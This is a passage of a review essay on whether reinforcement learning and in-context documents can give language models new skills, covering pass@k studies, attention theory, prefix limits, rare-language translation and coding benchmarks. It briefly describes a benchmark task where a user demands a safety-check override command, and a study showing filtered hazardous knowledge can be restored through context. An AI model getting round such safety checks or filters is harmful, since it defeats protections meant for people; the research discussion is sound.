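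### Whether reinforcement learning adds skills

A stronger claim than P2 is that skills can come only from broad pretraining, and that post-training merely brings them out. The main evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

Researchers compared models before and after this training using a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. During another training run, the score for a single attempt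 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the score for 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems the models had solved. In one set, the original model had answered 25 such problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made good reasoning more frequent without adding new reasoning.

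*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why training on rewards alone might not help with the problems that most need a new approach. A common training method scores several attempts at the same problem by taking each attempt's reward, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the success scores about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so the model learns to favour the successful approach. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

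To get past this, Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. They did this three times. Averaged across five models, the method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

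Yue and colleagues had similarly found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than the original model, no matter how many attempts each was given. So even researchers sceptical of reinforcement learning found that a model can gain new procedures after pretraining, provided it trains on text that demonstrates them.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, argue that the conflicting results come from testing different levels of difficulty. They controlled everything their models saw by training them from scratch on invented word problems that took two to ten operations to solve. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on the first attempt but not over 128 attempts, as in the earlier study. When they instead applied reinforcement learning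 to problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, the success rate over 128 attempts rose by as much as 42 points on harder problems. Training on problems that were far too hard for the models gave no such gain.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports the opposite, after training models on pairs of problems in which the answer to one fed into the next. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights went from 40% to 69%. The two results are compatible if models have to practice combining skills in order to learn it. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports that explanation,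 because practicing skills separately was not always enough for models to combine them, while practice on combined tasks carried over to the separate skills.

A model that has practised combining steps can sometimes combine them in new ways. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a puzzle where the player must reach a target by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers, and used arrangements of steps that had not appeared in training.

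Whether this counts as a new skill depends partly on the definition. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, class such gains as improvements to an existing strategy. They taught versions of a small model to do arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. Working forwards suits problems that ask for the result, and working backwards suits those that ask for the starting number. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the model that knew only the forward method levelled off at about 60%, and the one that knew only the backward method at about 50%. The model that knew both reached at least 95%, mainly by learning when to use each, and did not develop a third method.

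The experiment supports the claim that a strategy must be present before reinforcement learning begins. The paper presents the result as evidence for the importance of pretraining data, but the model learned the two methods after pretraining, through fine-tuning on 2,048 worked examples. A small amount of post-training was therefore enough to supply the strategy.

All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and mostly short problems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would change their result.

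### How many instances are enough

P2 holds whichever side of this dispute is right, because it covers post-training too. The word "many" in P2 is less well supported. Cai and colleagues used about 60 worked solutions to extend the range of problems a model could solve, and the alignment literature could provide far more than 60. But their models had already trained on a lot of mathematics, so they probably learned new uses of familiar steps. Whether a few dozen examples of alignment research would help as much depends on how many of its steps are already familiar from other fields, which is the subject of P4.

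Zhang and colleagues tested how much early exposure to an unfamiliar subject a model needs before it can apply its skill there. They pretrained models mainly on word problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and added a few of the simplest problems in a second setting. They then used reinforcement learning on both settings. The models failed to transfer their skill to the second setting when it made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, but when it made up 1%, they could solve even problems that took 20 operations.

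If the share of training data matters most, this would be discouraging for alignment research, because the 2022 inventory of the field amounts to a far smaller share of DeepSeek-V4's training data than the 0.1% that failed. In absolute terms, the inventory compares better. Zhang and colleagues used 10 billion tokens in total, so 1% was 100 million tokens, only a little more than the inventory's full dataset. Because they kept the total fixed, their experiment cannot show whether the share or the amount made the difference. Their models were also trained only on these word problems, whereas a general-purpose model has also been trained on a wide range of text from the fields that alignment research borrows from.

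Reinforcement learning could in principle make up for scarce text by letting a model practise, but all the experiments here used problems with known answers. No program can mark a model's choice of which lie-detector study to run next, so developers would need expert judges or a rough substitute such as citation counts.

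## What text in the context can change in a trained model

P3 is the premise that a document in context can give a model information but not a research skill. It is partly a claim about what a model with fixed weights can do with new text. Theorists have proved one limit that favours P3 and several results that count against it. Experimenters have also found cases where a model gains more from documents in its context than from training on them.

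### How attention works

Almost all large language models are transformers, networks that alternate feed-forward layers with the attention layers that carry information between tokens. Suppose a model's context contains the sentence "The tallest mountain on Zog is Wirtu" and, later on, the words "Zog's tallest mountain is". To produce the next word, the model goes through roughly these steps:

1. It turns every token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers.
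2. In each attention layer, the weights convert each token's vector into three others, called a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query describes what information would be useful at that position, the key describes what a token has to offer, and the value is the information itself.
3. The layer compares the query of the latest token, "is", with the keys of all the tokens so far. The better the match, the larger the share of attention a token gets. The shares add up to 1.
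4. The layer multiplies each value by its share and adds up the results. If "Wirtu" has a large share, the total mostly carries information about Wirtu.
5. A feed-forward layer processes the total, and the next attention layer starts from there. After the last layer, the vector at "is" determines the probability of every possible next token.

Leaving out a scaling constant, the share that token *i* gives to token *j* is

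A(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(qᵢ · kᵣ)

and the layer's output at token *i* is tᵢ = Σⱼ A(i, j) vⱼ. Here q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.

Training fixes how a layer computes queries, keys and values, but their values depend on the text. If the document names a different mountain, a different value vector reaches the last token and the answer changes. Text can also change how the model handles other text. The instruction "translate into French" produces vectors that later tokens draw on, so the model translates the next sentence. This works only if the model already knows French. The dispute over P3 is about whether every skill that a document seems to bring out must also already be in the model.

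### Recognising a task or learning one

An influential early account says that it is. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, gives "Polish" the highest probability. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model has read many short biographies, which tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. In pretraining it learned to work out what kind of document it was dealing with, because that helps to predict the next word. The examples in the prompt let it do the same again:

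p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over the "concepts", or hidden document types, that the model learned in pretraining. With more examples in the prompt, the right concept gets more of the weight. Xie and colleagues proved that, in a simplified artificial language, the right concept ends up with nearly all the weight if it differs enough from the others. But they assumed that the model had met this concept in pretraining, so their proof cannot show that models never learn new ones.

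Selection can find the right rule only if the model has already learned it. Suppose training has taught a model only two rules, y = x and y = 2x, and the data have a noise variance of 0.25. The weight on each rule is then proportional to exp(−E / 0.5), where E is the sum of its squared errors on the examples. After the example x = 1, y = 1.9, the doubling rule has 83% of the weight, and after x = 2, y = 4.1, it has more than 99.99%. But suppose the true rule is y = 5x, and the examples are (1, 5) and (2, 10). Doubling still fits better than y = x, so it gets nearly all the weight, and the model predicts 6 for x = 3, where the answer is 15. More examples would only increase the weight on the wrong rule. A model that had learned a general method for fitting lines would estimate the slope as 25 / 5.25, or about 4.76, and predict 14.3.

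In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which of the two a transformer does. They used rules with eight slopes instead of one, put up to 16 examples in the context, and varied the number of different rules in pretraining. With up to about 64 rules, the model behaved like the selector in the calculation and did badly on new rules. The effect of further training on the same rules changed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below that threshold, it pushed the model towards selecting among those rules, and above it, towards the general method, which works for rules the model hasn't been trained on.

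This is good evidence that a trained model can do more than pick from a list. It also fits P2, the premise that skills come from training on many instances, since the general method appeared only after training on thousands of rules. The model learned to infer a new rule from a few examples, but the new rules were all of the same kind as the old ones, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn from context how to solve a different kind of problem.

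Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, looked for the same distinction in real language models. They use "task recognition" for identifying a familiar task from the examples, and "task learning" for picking up a new link between inputs and answers. They used 16 sets of classification problems, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. In one condition they gave the examples random labels, so a model could recognize the task but learn nothing from how inputs and labels were paired. In another, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, so the model had to learn which number stood for which class.

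With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same regardless of model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With arbitrary numbers as labels, small models did poorly, but accuracy rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with the numbers as with ordinary, correct labels. The gains were smaller on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

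The model could already tell a good review from a bad one, so the only new information in the examples was which label stood for which answer. Pan and colleagues accept that what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches a pattern in the examples to something from pretraining.

Later work has not settled the boundary between the two. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models do worse at in-context learning when the competition is stronger. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the selection account to large, practical models. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes work in which transformers behaved like ideal selectors and still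 handled types of function that were missing from pretraining. If a model can select among general methods, selection could let it handle many new tasks. P3 would then depend on whether the model has the methods that research requires.

### A limit on what a prompt can change

The best formal argument for P3 comes from Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* They study prefixes, which are sets of vectors inserted before the input at every layer. Prefixes are more powerful than prompts because researchers can choose the vectors freely, whereas a prompt must consist of tokens. Every prompt is equivalent to some prefix, so anything that is impossible for any prefix is also impossible for a prompt.

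Suppose a prefix of one vector comes before a request. In the formula for A(i, j), the top line stays the same for every token of the request, and the bottom line gains one extra term. If the prefix takes a share *a* of the attention, then

A′(i, j) = (1 − a) × A(i, j)

t′ᵢ = a × v₀ + (1 − a) × tᵢ

where v₀ is the prefix's value. If three words of the request had shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix takes half of the attention, they now have 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still gets twice as much as the second. The prefix also pushes the layer's output towards v₀, but it cannot make the layer attend more to the third word than to the first. Fine-tuning can, because it changes how the layer makes queries and keys.

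Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. After fine-tuning, it could sort them into descending order 85% of the time. With the best prefix they could train, it never did so correctly, because it still attended to the smallest digits first. But when they pretrained a model on a mix of four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two), a prefix could make it do any one of them at least 90% of the time.

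A deeper model, pretrained on the same four tasks, could also combine tasks it had only learned separately. With a prefix of 12 vectors, it sorted the digits and added one to each with 93% accuracy. On a new task that required counting how often each digit appeared, the best prefix reached only 1%. In a smaller model, a form of fine-tuning that adjusted exactly as many numbers as the prefix contained reached 92% on the counting task. Petrov and colleagues conclude that context can bring out and combine skills from pretraining but may not be able to add a completely new one. They expected that a model would fail to translate into a language absent from its training data, however many translated sentences it had in its context. Experimenters have since tried giving models grammar books for rare languages.

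The theorem assumes that the prefix does not change the request's vectors entering the layer. For an ordinary prompt, this is true only in the first attention layer. In later layers, the request's vectors already depend on the prompt, so the prompt can change which words attend to which. Petrov and colleagues show, for a simplified pair of layers, that these changes are still more restricted than those from fine-tuning. The proof also assumes that the prompt comes before the request, so it may not apply to one placed after it.

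The theorem restricts a team with fifty papers less than it seems to. It covers how the words of the request attend to each other, but the contents of the papers reach the model through the other part of the formula, a × v₀. With a long document, v₀ is a mixture of thousands of values, and the request affects which ones get the most weight. A prefix of 12 vectors can push the output in at most 12 independent directions, but a paper of ten thousand tokens is much less limited. In practice, the trained prefixes used even fewer directions, because the model divided its attention among the 12 vectors in nearly the same way for every input. With a document, the model has to divide its attention differently for different requests, or it could not find a particular fact in a long text.

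Other researchers doubt that fixed attention is the real obstacle. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes change the attention patterns of large language models considerably, and that longer ones change them more, although prefix-tuning still performs badly. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) argues that limits should be expected for a different reason, because pretraining determines how a model updates its predictions as it reads. For example, a model trained to predict tosses of coins that could have any bias can estimate one coin's bias from its tosses. But no sequence of tosses will get it to expect a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with nothing in between, because each toss only shifts or narrows a single estimate. In the experiments, even a freely chosen prefix did not fully overcome this limit, whereas training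 the weights is more flexible.

### Prompts that can compute anything

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) later proved a result that seems to contradict the earlier one, in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*. With the right weights, a prefix on a single attention head (one of the units that make up an attention layer) can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy. Changing only the prefix can then produce a different function while the weights stay fixed. Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), explains why the two results are compatible. The model can approximate the function without changing how the parts of the input attend to each other, and it never does change this.

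Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a similar result for prompts made of ordinary tokens. They designed a transformer that can carry out any computation a computer can, if the prompt contains a suitable program. The program runs on an imaginary machine with two tapes of zeros and ones, and uses seven kinds of instruction: move left, move right, write 0, write 1, jump if the current cell is 0, jump if it is 1, and halt. The transformer writes out each step as it goes, so it can work out the state of the tapes at any point. The method is fairly efficient, since a computation that takes *t* steps on a standard theoretical computer takes the transformer at most around *t* × log *t* steps.

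In this design, the weights contain a general ability to follow instructions, and the prompt contains the particular skill. The reply to Ryle's regress depends on this separation, and Qiu and colleagues show that a transformer can have it. P3 is therefore false if it means that no text could ever give a fixed model a new skill.

We can infer very little from that about ordinary documents. Qiu and colleagues set the weights by hand, and assumed exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention. Nobody has shown that pretraining on human writing produces weights like these. The prompts also encode programs for the model to run, unlike the documents in a research library.

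Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a wide range of smooth functions if it gets the right prompt. The prompt consists of vectors calculated to make the layer average known values of the function, giving more weight to values at points near the input. Such a network cannot read English. Everything it can do comes from the prompt, and whoever calculated the prompt needed to know the function's values first, but a team that wants a model to show good research taste has no such values to start from.

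A real language model falls somewhere between the hand-built transformer and the computer with the textbook. It has learned to follow many instructions in prose, so it can act on some of what a document explains, but experiments are needed to find out how much.

### When context beats training

P2 and P3 together suggest that a model should get more from training on a document than from reading it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its context, then asked it questions whose answers followed from the documents but did not appear in them.

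The first test used invented celebrities. The documents might describe Daphne Barrington as the director of a film, and the question would ask who directed it. Earlier researchers had found that models trained on such a fact in one direction usually can't use it in the other, a failure they named the reversal curse. After fine-tuning, Gemini got almost none of these questions right, because it always chose names that had been answers during training. With all the documents in its context, it got nearly all of them right.

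Putting the facts in context also worked better when they formed simple syllogisms in nonsense words (all glon are yomp, all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp). It worked better again on a larger set of 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, all with nonsense names, even though the context included only an eighth of the articles. Having the articles in context barely helped with the hardest questions, which were about categories for which the articles said only what larger category they belonged to.

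In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues used an invented procedure called the "derivatoid", which resembles the derivative in calculus. It turns 35ˣ into x³⁵ and sin into "meep", and turns a product *uv* into *vu* plus the product of the two derivatoids. The model saw only worked examples, not the rules, and then had to transform combinations that the examples did not cover. When there were few examples, it did better with them in context than after fine-tuning on them. More examples improved the fine-tuned model but made little difference in context. The score measured the output's overlap with the right answer, so a partly wrong answer still earned credit. Even so, this is evidence against P3 for a simple procedure, because the model could apply it to new cases after seeing a few demonstrations.

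Context is not always better than fine-tuning. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on some questions with the documents in context than after fine-tuning. Context also helped less when the celebrities had nonsense names, so it might help less in a field with a lot of unfamiliar vocabulary. Fine-tuning often did better than context when the researchers had a model read the documents in context and write out what followed from them, then added those inferences to the training data. This means fine-tuning had done worse partly because the original documents didn't state those inferences.

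The experiments also compared context with fine-tuning on a small collection, while P2 is about broad training on many instances. Gemini could reverse a statement or follow a syllogism in its context because it had learned to do so in pretraining. The experiments show that such skills work well on new facts placed in context, which is encouraging if the model already has the skills needed for alignment research.

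### Learning to use what is in the context

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch so they could control which skills the models had. The title refers to rat experiments that began in the 1920s. Rats that were not hungry ignored the food they passed in a maze but went straight to it when they were hungry later, so they had learned where it was before they had any use for it.

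One experiment used 4,096 codebooks, each of which replaced 40 symbols with symbols from a larger set. For some codebooks, a few of the replacements appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message. After training, the model could recite those definitions, and it could encode messages that needed those replacements if the definition was in its context. Without the definition in context, it failed almost completely, so it could not apply the definitions it had memorized.

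The researchers then added retrieval, giving each model a relevant training document and a few irrelevant ones during training and testing. Models with retrieval did well at encoding the messages and at reversing facts about a thousand invented entities. Retrieving only irrelevant documents did not help, and neither did training on more text at each step. Retrieval also helped in a maze like the rats', where the model had to find objects it had often passed but never looked for. The model still did much worse with these objects than with familiar targets.

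Retrieval worked well only if the training had included practice in using context. In the reversal experiment, an eighth of the training sequences showed a fact and its reversal together, so the model could learn to get one from the other. When Lampinen and colleagues removed these sequences, the model with retrieval got only about 12% of the reversals right. In the codebook experiment, they removed the documents that contained both a definition and an encoded message, and accuracy was about 6%. These models had still trained with retrieved documents in their context, but that alone did not teach them to use the documents.

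This is the most useful result for judging P3, because it explains when a document will fail to help. The model may have the right page in its context and still lack the practice needed to use it. Lampinen and colleagues also made sure that the relevant document was in the context. A real system has to find it first, and they leave that problem open.

A general-purpose model has had far more practice than these small ones. Its training text includes textbooks that explain a method and then apply it, and forum threads in which people use what others wrote earlier. Practice in using a literature to decide what to study is probably rarer, but many papers review earlier work in the introduction and then state a question that work left open. A model trained on thousands of such introductions in biology or economics might do the same with fifty papers on lie detectors. To test how far this practice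 carries over, researchers need a model that reads well but was trained on nothing about the subject.

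## Learning from documents a subject that training left out

Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present in *Introducing talkie*, comes close to such a model. It has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Digital computers did not exist then, so almost anything talkie can do with a computer program has to come from its context.

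### Python for a model from 1930

Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a standard set of short Python programming problems. Each problem gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, and the model has to write the rest. The researchers put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the context as examples. A problem counted as solved if at least one of the model's 100 attempts was correct. They tested a series of historical models, each paired with a model of the same design trained on web pages, which include code.

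The twins did far better. The historical models improved slowly but steadily with scale, but all their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example in the context.

One of these successes was on a cipher problem, which included a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet and asked for a function that decodes it. The encoding function numbers the letters from 0, adds 5, and takes the remainder after division by 26, so letters near the end of the alphabet wrap round to the beginning. For example, *x* is 23, and 23 + 5 = 28, which leaves a remainder of 2, or *c*. Talkie copied the line of code and changed the plus sign to a minus. Decoding *c* then gives 2 − 5 = −3, and Python's remainder for −3 is 23, which is *x* again.

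Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, but the edit required very little knowledge of Python. In some programming languages the remainder of −3 is −3, and the same edit would fail. The edit didn't require knowing which rule Python follows, because it didn't change that part of the line. Talkie also had 100 attempts, so a model that tends to copy an example with one small change could have found the answer by luck.

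The gap between the twins is what P2 predicts, since the web-trained models had seen many programs in training. Some of the gap might come from talkie's poorer training text, because scanning software makes many mistakes with old print. In one comparison, models trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. But talkie performed about as well as its twin on language understanding and numeracy, so poor text probably doesn't explain most of the gap in programming. Some later writing also slipped past the filter, so talkie knows a little about the Second World War, and any leaked text about computers would have helped it program.

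The result is weaker evidence for P3, the premise that documents in context cannot form a skill. Talkie was given a handful of functions with no explanation of the symbols, and an intelligent person from 1930 might not have done much better. Providing a Python textbook would make the test fairer. Using a larger model would too, since Pan and colleagues found that the ability to learn new links from examples rises steeply with model size. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a historical model at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated that enough old text survives to train one about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

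### One grammar book

Rare languages allow a similar test with much larger models. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book around Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua that is almost absent from the web. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the benchmark's materials as a linguist's grammar of the language, a word list and 375 sentences with English translations. Tanzer and colleagues concluded that a model could learn to translate Kalamang by reading these materials.

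In the Kalamang for "the dog ate the fish", the word for "fish" comes before the word for "ate". A grammar book can teach this word order by stating the rule, or by printing the sentence with its translation and leaving the reader to notice. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested whether the models were using the book's explanations or its translated examples. They put each part separately into the context of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

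| In the context | Tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but they account for about 85% of its benefit when the model translates into Kalamang and all of it when the model translates into English. Adding the explanations to the examples raised the score by 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang and lowered it by 0.3 for translation into English. When Aycock and colleagues laid out the examples more neatly, with a label for each part of a word, the explanations' advantage for translation into Kalamang shrank to 0.7 points.

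On their own, the explanations still doubled the score, more likely because of the vocabulary in them than because the model learned grammar from them. A word list with no grammar scored 29.1 on translation into Kalamang, well above the explanations. Aycock and colleagues could also predict the score under each condition fairly well from the share of the test's words that appeared in the context. Much of what the model gained from the book was therefore facts about what words mean.

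Petrov and colleagues had expected that a model could not learn to translate into a new language from context alone. With the whole book and 400 extra sentence pairs in its context, Gemini scored 43.7 when translating into Kalamang. Without help, it scored 42.5 when translating into Nepali, a language in its training data. The Kalamang test had only 100 sentences, mostly short and easy, so the similar scores do not mean that Gemini knew the two languages equally well. But it had clearly gained a usable ability from the text it was given. That ability was only partly new, because Gemini could already translate between many other languages.

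The explanations may have helped so little because the author wrote the book for linguists, not learners, or because the useful passages were hard to find among 80,000 tokens. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) tests the second possibility with Manchu. The researchers matched grammatical features by hand to passages in a grammar book and gave the model only the passages relevant to each sentence. The more detailed explanations still improved the translations only slightly.

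Gemini did make some use of grammar on tasks about grammar. Aycock and colleagues replaced the explanations with a standardised list of the language's features, such as its usual word order. Adding this list to the translated examples made the model up to 3 points better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. It also improved at labelling the parts of words, but by less than a point on a test of 97 sentences.

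All these results come from a model released in 2024. A later model may be better at using explanations, and practice may help too. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) presents reinforcement learning as a way to get models to translate unfamiliar languages from dictionary entries, translated sentences and grammar passages in their context.

The result for selected examples may be the most useful one for a team choosing what to load. When Aycock and colleagues picked five translated examples for each word in a sentence, Gemini scored 38.9 on translation into Kalamang using about 800 tokens, higher than it did with the whole book. If research skills work the same way, a few well-chosen cases of good judgement might help more than a long guide to it.

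### Programming from the manual

A manual can list every command in a programming language, so researchers can rule out missing vocabulary as the obstacle. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five esoteric languages, which have almost no practical use. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks mean anything, and a program in Shakespeare looks like dialogue from a play. The researchers found 684,596 projects tagged as Python on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but only 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace and 11 for Shakespeare. The models had probably seen some code in these languages during training, but very little.

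Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted the same 80 problems in each language with its full documentation in their context. A program had to pass six tests to count as correct. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but the highest score in any of the five languages with documentation alone was 6.2%. Adding three solved examples raised the average by 0.8 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. Allowing eight attempts at each problem also made little difference.

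The best result came when the models could run their programs, see the errors and try again up to five times. GPT-5.4 then solved nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98, a language whose programs are laid out on a two-dimensional grid. All nine were among the easiest 20. The next level includes a cipher like the one talkie decoded, but no model solved any problem at that level with only the documentation and up to three examples. Talkie had a nearly complete answer to edit, while these models had to build one from the language's basic commands.

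A programmer can know every command in Brainfuck and still know little about how to write programs in it. The language has eight commands, which move along a row of numbered cells, add or subtract 1, read or print a character, and repeat a block until the current cell is zero. If the first two cells hold 3 and 4, the program `[->+<]` adds them. It subtracts 1 from the first cell, moves right, adds 1 to the second, moves back, and repeats until the first cell is empty and the second holds 7. Printing a sum such as 12 is harder because the program has to separate the two digits. The language has no command for division, so the programmer has to build it out of loops like this one while keeping track of what is in every cell.

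GPT-5.4's errors differed between languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it mostly wrote valid code and often had the right general method, but made a slip in carrying it out, such as ending up one cell away from the correct one. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, the three rarest languages apart from Befunge-98, between 70% and 100% of its programs failed before running. In Shakespeare, for example, it let characters speak before introducing them. It broke these rules even though it had been given them, which is good evidence that a model, like a person, can have a rule and still fail to apply it.

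This is the best support for P3 among these experiments, but Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are awkward by design as well as rare. A person with the manual would also find them hard, and the comparison with Python cannot separate the effect of awkwardness from that of rarity. The models also had to write every program directly. With a computer, a model could use its existing skill in Python to write a program that translates simpler code into Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra expected scores to rise as models improved.

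They also point to a 2025 study by Michael Wang and colleagues, who tested models on less unfamiliar programming languages. Examples in the context raised accuracy on Pyth, a compact relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%, probably because the models could connect Pyth to Python. This makes P4, the premise that skills from other fields don't transfer to alignment research, more important to the argument, because documents about lie detectors will be much easier to use if the work resembles other experimental science.

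### Rules that experts invented

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of subjects. Experts wrote 500 sets of documents containing material that models were unlikely to have been trained on. They invented some of it, such as the legal system of a fictional country, made some by altering existing material, and took some from obscure or very recent sources. Models had to complete 1,899 tasks, such as deciding a case under the invented law or finding a pattern in experimental data. The documents averaged about 10,000 tokens and contained all the information needed, so the models did not have to search elsewhere.

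Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, the ten models solved 17.2% on average, and the best of them, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%.

The scoring was strict because a model had to meet every requirement of a task, and tasks had an average of 16.6 requirements. A model with a 95% chance of meeting each of 16 independent requirements would meet them all only 44% of the time. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 solved only 22.6% of the tasks but met 76% of the individual requirements, and many of its failures were near misses.

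In one task, a user wants a drone to deliver hazardous material urgently in gusty winds and tells the model to skip the safety checks with the command `force_launch_override()`. The documentation lists no such command, and Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it. But its alternative plan left out the request for airspace clearance, which the documentation requires, and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four requirements.

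Zhong and colleagues looked at the 281 tasks where GPT-5.1 missed exactly one requirement. In about three-quarters of them, it had broken a local rule, such as one requiring a certain label, order or check, rather than getting the content wrong. Nearly all the rules the benchmark tested could be traced to the documents, but only 23% could be worked out from the user's request, so the model had to notice for itself that a rule applied.

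They then asked the model to look for the rules first. It read the documents and listed every requirement for an acceptable answer, wrote a draft with the list in view, checked the draft against each item, and fixed what was wrong. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 28.1%, with similar gains for two other models. Lists from unrelated tasks lowered the score, so the extra checking alone did not produce the gain. None of the twelve retrieval, self-correction and checking methods they tested for comparison beat simply loading the documents by more than a point.

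The lists covered 94% of the benchmark's own rules, so the model could find almost all of them when asked. It had failed to look for them unprompted, much as Ryle's student knows a rule but does not see that it applies. In such cases, a better instruction can make up for some of the missing skill. This is harder to do for research, because a list drawn from fifty papers can include only the standards that the papers state or demonstrate, and none of them contains the warning about scripted lies.

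Dou and colleagues also compared two kinds of legal task. In the first, the model had to find and apply the right provision from regulations in the documents. Every model solved more than 29% of these, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. In the second, the model had to advise on a messy situation by working out who was involved, weighing the evidence and reasoning from principles. All the models whose results they compared did worse at this, one of them by more than 25 percentage points. Both kinds of task relied on unfamiliar law in the context, so the need for judgement may explain the difference, though the tasks and documents varied in other ways too. Choosing the next study on lie detectors is more like the second kind of task.

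The average score was lowest, at 11.8%, for tasks that involved finding patterns in data or working in a simulated environment. Dou and colleagues think the documents supply new knowledge while the model brings its own ability to reason with it. If so, the benchmark provides little evidence about whether a document can give a model a new skill. But a model whose score rises from under 1% to 24% through reading has done more than quote facts, because it has applied unfamiliar rules to cases the documents don't describe.

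### Leaving papers out on purpose

In all these experiments, the subject was missing from training because it was rare, new or invented. Developers can also remove a subject deliberately. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about hazardous biology out of pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models lacked the hazardous knowledge, kept their other abilities, and resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. But they could still use the information when someone put it in their context.

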